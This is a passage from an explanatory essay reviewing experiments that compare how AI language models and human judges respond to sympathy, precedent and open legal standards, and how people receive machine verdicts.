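A hundred of the judges in the visa case were federal judges, who also set a sentence. Those who ruled that the act was forgery gave the father an average of 5.2 months and the cartel's man 7.9. Judges may lawfully consider motives when they set a sentence, so they could have expressed all their sympathy in the sentence, but they also let it affect their reading of the law.

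The other 121 judges in the strip-search case read that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of everyone the city had searched. Among these judges, the gap between the student and the robber was 14 percentage points rather than 34. The reminder that the ruling would affect other people seems to have reduced the student's advantage, although the evidence for this change was only marginally significant.

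The researchers chose close legal questions and very different people, and they gave the judges few options. A judge in a real case might convict the dying man and suspend his sentence. The effect also does not always appear. When 60 appeal judges in Ohio read an earlier version of the strip-search case, a Catholic nun did slightly worse than an armed robber, but chance could explain the difference.

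Judges can respond to sympathy and still be fairly predictable. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that small formulas, fitted separately to each judge, capture most of the decisions studied, though the judges sometimes differed sharply over similar defendants. Judges can also be consistently wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting who will misbehave on release.

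### GPT-4o and a war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 American federal judges had taken. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the test around a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges read the facts, the lawyers' briefs, the statute and a summary of the lower court's decision, then ruled on the defendant's appeal.

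The experiment had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with precedent (earlier rulings by higher courts) that either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Someone who followed only precedent would change the ruling when the precedent changed but not when the portrayal did, while someone who followed only sympathy would change it only when the portrayal changed.

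The judges responded to sympathy and were much less affected by precedent. GPT-4o and a group of law students who had taken the same test responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none of their prompts worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes two of these attempts. In one, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule. In the other, they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

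The failed prompts show only that those instructions did not overcome what GPT-4o had learned. They cannot establish the summary's conclusion that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, because architecture is the structure of the network, and a developer can train the same network to behave in many different ways.

The sample of human judges is also small. The 31 judges were split across four versions, with about eight for each, so one judge deciding differently would change that version's result by about 12 percentage points. The much larger experiments by Wistrich and colleagues make it more believable that sympathy affects judges, but they did not vary precedent.

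### GPT-5 and a car accident

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, returned to the kind of question for which D'Amato had proposed his regression in 1977. A passenger is hurt in a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, and a court in another state has to decide which state's law applies. Some participants had to imagine being judges in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule for such cases, and others in South Dakota, which has a flexible standard.

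According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment also varied how sympathetic the parties were and compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, though some other models made errors. The judges gave that answer significantly less often than GPT-5. They did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference could be due to chance.

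University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report of a lecture by Posner, adds that the judges occasionally got facts or law wrong. Those were clear mistakes, but the study counted every departure from the doctrine as an error, and Posner and Saran point out that a flexible standard gives judges some discretion. A judge who used that discretion to avoid an unfair result would lose a mark. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it applied the doctrine reliably, but not that its decisions were better in every case.

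### Simulated jurors and defendants who say sorry

In other experiments, models did respond to a person's story. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. In one, a woman had stabbed her partner during a fight after weeks of threats. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. Each juror gave a verdict with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The possible verdicts ranged from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime) on an expert's scale.

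The statement usually made no difference, but its effect varied from model to model.

| Model | More lenient after the statement | Harsher after the statement | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | +0.59 |

Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average. Remorse helped defendants with some models, hurt them with others, and had no clear effect with half of them. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission of guilt, which is a reasonable inference when the jury still has to decide what the defendant did. Remorse usually helped when Saim and Jiang added it to their sentences, perhaps because nobody disputed what the person had done.

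The match between juror and defendant mattered more than remorse or emotional force. Wu scored each juror's politics from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), scored each defendant by which side would sympathise more, and multiplied the two. A liberal juror at +4 and a defendant at +3 score 12, while a conservative juror at −4 and the same defendant score −12. For most models, a statement helped the defendant more when the product was higher. One juror played by GPT-5 Mini said that "as a mother" she felt deep compassion for the defendant.

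Wu compares these results with research on human juries, in which most jurors also keep their first opinion. The resemblance is weak evidence that the models reason as jurors do, because many procedures would leave most verdicts unchanged. The statements contained arguments, such as self-defence, as well as emotion, so a model that changed its verdict might have responded only to the argument. A model can also give a different answer when it reads the same text again, so some of the changes may be random.

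Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether models rate a person's moral character higher when that person is a victim. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, but people rate a victim's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale. Five models rated Lucia between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke the iPad.

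This was a small study, with ten answers per prompt, and it asked the models for their opinion of Lucia, not whether they would rule in her favour. Liu also asked the models how much money to award employees who had suffered discrimination. They awarded between 1.6 and 3 times as much if the employer was a prestigious company. Research on human cases found a difference of 3 times. A model that applies legal rules carefully may therefore be less careful when it has to choose a number without a rule.

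### What counts as reasonable

Much of the law relies on such open judgements. For example, a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute sets the number of minutes. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those from a survey of 500 people. The study did not vary anyone's emotions or how sympathetic they were, so it tests only whether models share ordinary people's standards.

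The models' answers usually fell within the range of the human ones. Where they differed, they often favoured the government or companies.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
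| Ban on working for an employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The models also agreed with each other far more than people did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24 hours, which is the period many American states require. They may have been recalling legal rules when they were asked for a judgement. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning, which might have encouraged this.

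*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a similar comparison on another legal task. Three models' answers were 20 to 24 percentage points away from the average human answer, and a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away. One model's answer was therefore about as good an estimate of public opinion as one person's. But averaging 12 people's answers cancels out many of their differences, whereas averaging the answers of 12 models that mostly agree would not remove the error they share.

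### Why the results differ

Sympathy was relevant to the question in only some of the experiments. The father's reasons for coming to the United States have no bearing on whether he forged a document, and an injured passenger's likeability has no bearing on whether Kansas law applies. But the jurors in Wu's cases had to decide whether to believe a frightened woman who said she had acted in self-defence, and her statement was part of the evidence. Liu asked directly for an opinion of somebody's character. A model could behave consistently in all these experiments by responding to a person's story only when it is relevant to the question.

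The studies also gave their models different instructions. Posner and Saran asked theirs to decide as judges, while Wu gave each simulated juror a life history and political views and asked for a decision typical of a jury. A model playing a young mother should sometimes answer as a young mother would. But instructions cannot explain the whole difference, because sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions even when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy. The choice of model also matters, since Wu's statements made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient and Qwen3 harsher under identical instructions.

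How much each of these differences contributes is unknown because the studies changed several at once. A better test would be to give the forged-visa case to several models and ask for both a ruling and a sentence.

| | Ruling on forgery | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | More lenient to the father | More lenient to the father |
| Model that ignores sympathy | Same for both men | Same for both men |
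| Model that uses sympathy only where the law allows it | Same for both men | More lenient to the father |

*Judge AI* asked only about the appeal, so its results cannot distinguish the kind of model in the second row from the kind in the third. The third kind would follow the law more closely than the judges did and still show mercy. A hospital could run the same test by telling a model that it may consider a patient's children in one set of cases and that it may not in another.

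### Training on what judges do

Although prompting failed, further training might still work. One way to start would be the method in *The Judge Variable* (2025), which trained separate models on the rulings of identified judges and a general model on similar cases from many judges. If a judge were consistently kinder to parents, a model trained on that judge's rulings could learn the habit, provided the records mentioned who was a parent. However, the paper studied differences between judges and did not set out to teach a model sympathy.

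Posner thinks part of the problem is the text models are usually trained on. In his lecture, he said that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out the judge's real motives. If a judge sides with a dying man because he is dying, the opinion will probably discuss the wording of the statute instead.

In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that when the law forces her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She will then probably announce the ruling in court instead of writing an opinion. This makes written opinions an incomplete record, and a model trained on them would have fewer examples of cases in which she disliked the result.

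Published text does contain some evidence of how feelings influence judges. An opinion may record that the defendant had cancer without mentioning sympathy, and a model could learn that such defendants tend to win. Judges' memoirs and studies such as *Heart Versus Head* also discuss the influence of feelings. GPT-4o may have been trained on much of this, yet it failed to predict that a panel of judges would respond to sympathy. It might have lacked the information, or its later training might have taught it to give the answer a law examiner would want.

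Developers could avoid relying on judges' official explanations by training models on experiments instead of written opinions. They could collect thousands of rulings on pairs of cases like the two visa cases, and reward a model for changing its rulings as often as judges do. This would be ordinary engineering and might well succeed. But a model trained to copy the judges in *Heart Versus Head* would also learn to charge a polluter from a neighboring state an extra half a million dollars. To keep the kindness to the father and remove the hostility to outsiders, developers would have to decide which of the judges' feelings the model should copy.

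### Whether formalism is a defect

Posner and Saran think that following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a worse judge. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a morally or socially bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They also point to the law students, who decided much as GPT-4o did, and Posner asked in his lecture whether people would want law students to be judges.

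The comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems. Students lack much that a judge needs, such as experience in assessing witnesses and running a trial, and people might object to student judges for those reasons alone. The students could be unfit to be judges and still be right about this appeal. A blind comparison of the judges' and students' rulings, like the contest Volokh proposed, would be better evidence.

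Most judges publicly side with formalism. At her Supreme Court confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan said that judging is "law all the way down". One reason for formalism is equality, since making an exception for a likeable defendant treats other defendants unequally. Another is that rulings set precedents, so a court that stretches a statute to help the dying man may have to stretch it again for someone who is only pretending to be ill.

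Justice William Brennan was unusual among judges in writing, in 1988, that sensitivity to one's passionate responses is a desirable part of judging. He credited empathy for one of his best-known opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which protected people on welfare from losing their benefits improperly. On this view, emotion can help a judge notice that a rule is causing harm its drafters did not consider, which a formalist applying the rule might miss.

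Both sides can find support in the experiments by Wistrich and colleagues. The same discretion allowed some judges to help a father and others to punish an outsider, and the researchers think neither group realized it was doing so. A judge who is unaware of a feeling cannot check whether it is a good reason for a decision. I think this is the strongest argument for formalism in questions of pure law. It is weaker in sentencing, where the law requires judges to consider a person's circumstances.

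When a higher court's ruling binds Norton to a result she dislikes, she may say so in a footnote and urge that court to reconsider. A formalist program could make a similar compromise by applying the rule and flagging harsh-looking results for a person with the authority to change the rule. Someone would first have to train it to recognise harshness, and the studies of hidden emotions suggest that models would miss some cases.

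Consistency can also make mistakes harder to notice. Posner and Saran note that human judges have different philosophies. When two judges disagree, the losing party has grounds for appeal, and a higher court may discover that the rule is unclear. If one model decided every case, it would treat like cases alike but repeat any mistake in all of them, and no disagreement would draw attention to it.

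### How people receive a machine's verdict

In his lecture, Posner cited surveys in which a majority of federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform that uses AI to help settle disputes. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge, asked language models whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the idea that consulting models about the meaning of words will make judging more objective.

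Newsom himself would not let a model make the final decision. According to Harvard Law School's account of a debate on the subject, he called his discomfort the "ick factor". Posner feels something similar about very close cases, in which he would want "a human to flip the coin".

Experiments suggest that many people share this reaction. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2023) found in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* that people expected an algorithmic judge to be cheaper and faster, but trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, where judges and formalist models are most likely to disagree.

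In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia confirmed that people consider a legal procedure less fair when a machine decides the case. But the gap narrowed when the machine's procedure included a hearing, or when people could understand how it reached its decision. Both studies asked about imaginary cases, and people who had actually lost a case or been refused a transplant might react differently.

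A hospital could therefore make its program more acceptable by letting patients speak before each recommendation. That would be an improvement if what they said could affect the result. If the program used only the years gained and the years waited, the hearing would give patients the false impression that someone had considered their circumstances.
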